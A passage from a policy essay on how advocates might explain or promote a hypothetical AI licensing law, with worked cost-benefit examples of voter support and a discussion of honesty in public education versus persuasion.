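Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require a licence to release any AI system above a certain level of capability. An independent laboratory would first test the system for dangerous abilities. New models would come out four months later than they otherwise would, and a $20 monthly subscription would rise to $23. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

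For a company with 20 million subscribers, an extra $3 a month comes to $720 million a year, probably far more than the tests would cost. The rest of the increase could arise because the company would pay for staff and computers for four months without earning anything from the new model, and because smaller rivals that could not afford a licence would no longer hold prices down.

A warning in support of the law might read:

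> The heads of several leading AI companies have said that AI could cause human extinction. Many prominent scientists agree. Others think this is very unlikely, and nobody can calculate the odds reliably. AI companies now decide for themselves whether a powerful new system is safe enough to release. You can ask your senator to vote for the AI licensing bill.

An explanation of the same law might read:

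> Under this bill, a company would need a licence to release its most powerful AI systems. An independent laboratory would test whether a system can help people build biological weapons, break into computer networks or escape human control. If the system failed, the company would have to fix it and apply again. New systems, including some that could help patients, would arrive about four months later than they would without the bill. A $20 subscription would cost about $23. The tests would catch some dangers but miss others. They would not cover systems that a company uses only internally, or foreign systems that people can download.

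Someone who fully believes the warning could still doubt that a licence would help. They would not learn from it what the laboratory would look for, how much the law would cost, or what would happen if China had no such law. They might reasonably conclude that the United States should build the most powerful AI first.

The explanation answers some of these questions but leaves out why the policy is needed. A reader who thinks AI is a slightly better search engine will see a four-month delay, a higher price and no benefit. Unlike the warning, the explanation also raises the concern that a company could keep using a dangerous system internally. Leicht believes that heavy-handed rules would encourage this and leave the public with less influence over AI. Advocates might respond by extending the licence to internal use, but inspectors would then need access to the companies' own computers, which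 would also have to be explained.

Neither message deals with distrust. Readers may suspect that the laboratory will end up working for the companies it tests, or that the government will use licences to punish companies it dislikes. Telling them how the laboratory appoints its staff and publishes its results might help a little. A few years of honest decisions would probably help more, but voters have to decide on the law before any of those decisions are made.

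Under favourable assumptions, the warning could be enough on its own to produce support. The person in the earlier example sees a 5% chance of harm, thinks the policy would remove 2% of it, and values avoiding the harm at $20,000. The licence is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.02 × 20,000 = $20 to them, less than the $36 a year it adds to the subscription. If the warning doubles the perceived chance of harm to 10%, the licence is worth $40 and the person supports it. With a carbon tax that cost $250, the same increase in perceived risk was not nearly enough.

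But the margin is only $4. If the person would also pay $10 to get new models on time, the total cost rises to $46 and they oppose the licence again. An explanation that raised their estimate of the licence's effect from 2% to 3% would increase its value to $60, and they would support it again. If an opponent convinced them that the tests were useless, that value would fall to zero, however frightened they were.

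A cheap safety rule may therefore need much less explanation than a carbon tax, unless its opponents persuade people that it is pointless.

### Education and persuasion

Campaigners have every right to persuade people, but it matters whether an organisation claims to be educating or persuading, because the two have different aims. Education succeeds if people understand a choice better, even if they then reject a proposed law, while persuasion succeeds only if they support it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the speaker would share a true and relevant fact that reduced support.

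Kuziemko and colleagues' estate tax experiment shows how information and persuasion can mix. Four sentences about who pays the estate tax raised support for the tax, but a slide with a picture of a mansion and an appeal to fairness raised support far more. A campaign can fairly use such pictures and appeals, but a school or government department should stick to something closer to the four sentences, because it serves people on both sides and spends their money.

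Anyone who claims to be educating the public about a safety law should state its drawbacks, including delays and who would wait longer for something useful. This can reduce support, as mentioning a higher energy bill did for data centres. But the climate policy film described drawbacks and still made people more favourable to the policies.

Advocates may also gain little by leaving out a policy's costs if their opponents then tell voters about them. Calling Washington's carbon charge a "fee" did not stop opponents from telling voters it was a tax. Voters who first learn of the costs from opponents have reason to wonder what else advocates left out.

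Public education should also convey uncertainty. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction should say 10%, and add that other experts disagree. Saying "AI will kill us all" may be more persuasive, but listeners would be acting on a claim the speaker doesn't believe.

Overstating certainty can also damage a movement later. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science had never identified one. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost and switch quickly to the message that "every fraction of a degree matters". The author sees a similar pattern in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Campaigners who tell the public that humanity has until a particular year will have trouble keeping its attention after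 that year passes.

Campaigns about everyday harms may be tempted to cite those harms in support of policies that don't address them. Citing lost jobs is honest in a campaign for retraining or wage insurance, but misleading in a campaign for a licensing law unless the campaign adds that a licensed system can still replace workers. Otherwise, people who backed the law to save jobs would have good reason to feel cheated.

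Advocates need similar care when they design a rule to be unobtrusive. A low cost is fine, but if a law places a large cost where people won't notice it, they can't judge whether the law is worth the money. A government that prefers to collect the cost from companies can still publish an estimate of how much companies will pass on to customers.

Leicht's strategy raises the hardest version of this problem because it delays some of the public's say over AI. Leicht admits this is troubling, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to seek a solution during their term, after which voters can judge their record. Representative government normally works this way, without a referendum on every technical standard. But that doesn't justify paying to keep politicians off the subject, because voters can't judge a record on an issue that candidates have agreed not to discuss.

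Leicht's answer also assumes that voters could reverse a bad decision later. They could repeal a licensing law that turned out to be too strict. But if the critics of rapid AI development are right, some decisions to build more powerful systems could not be undone at the next election.
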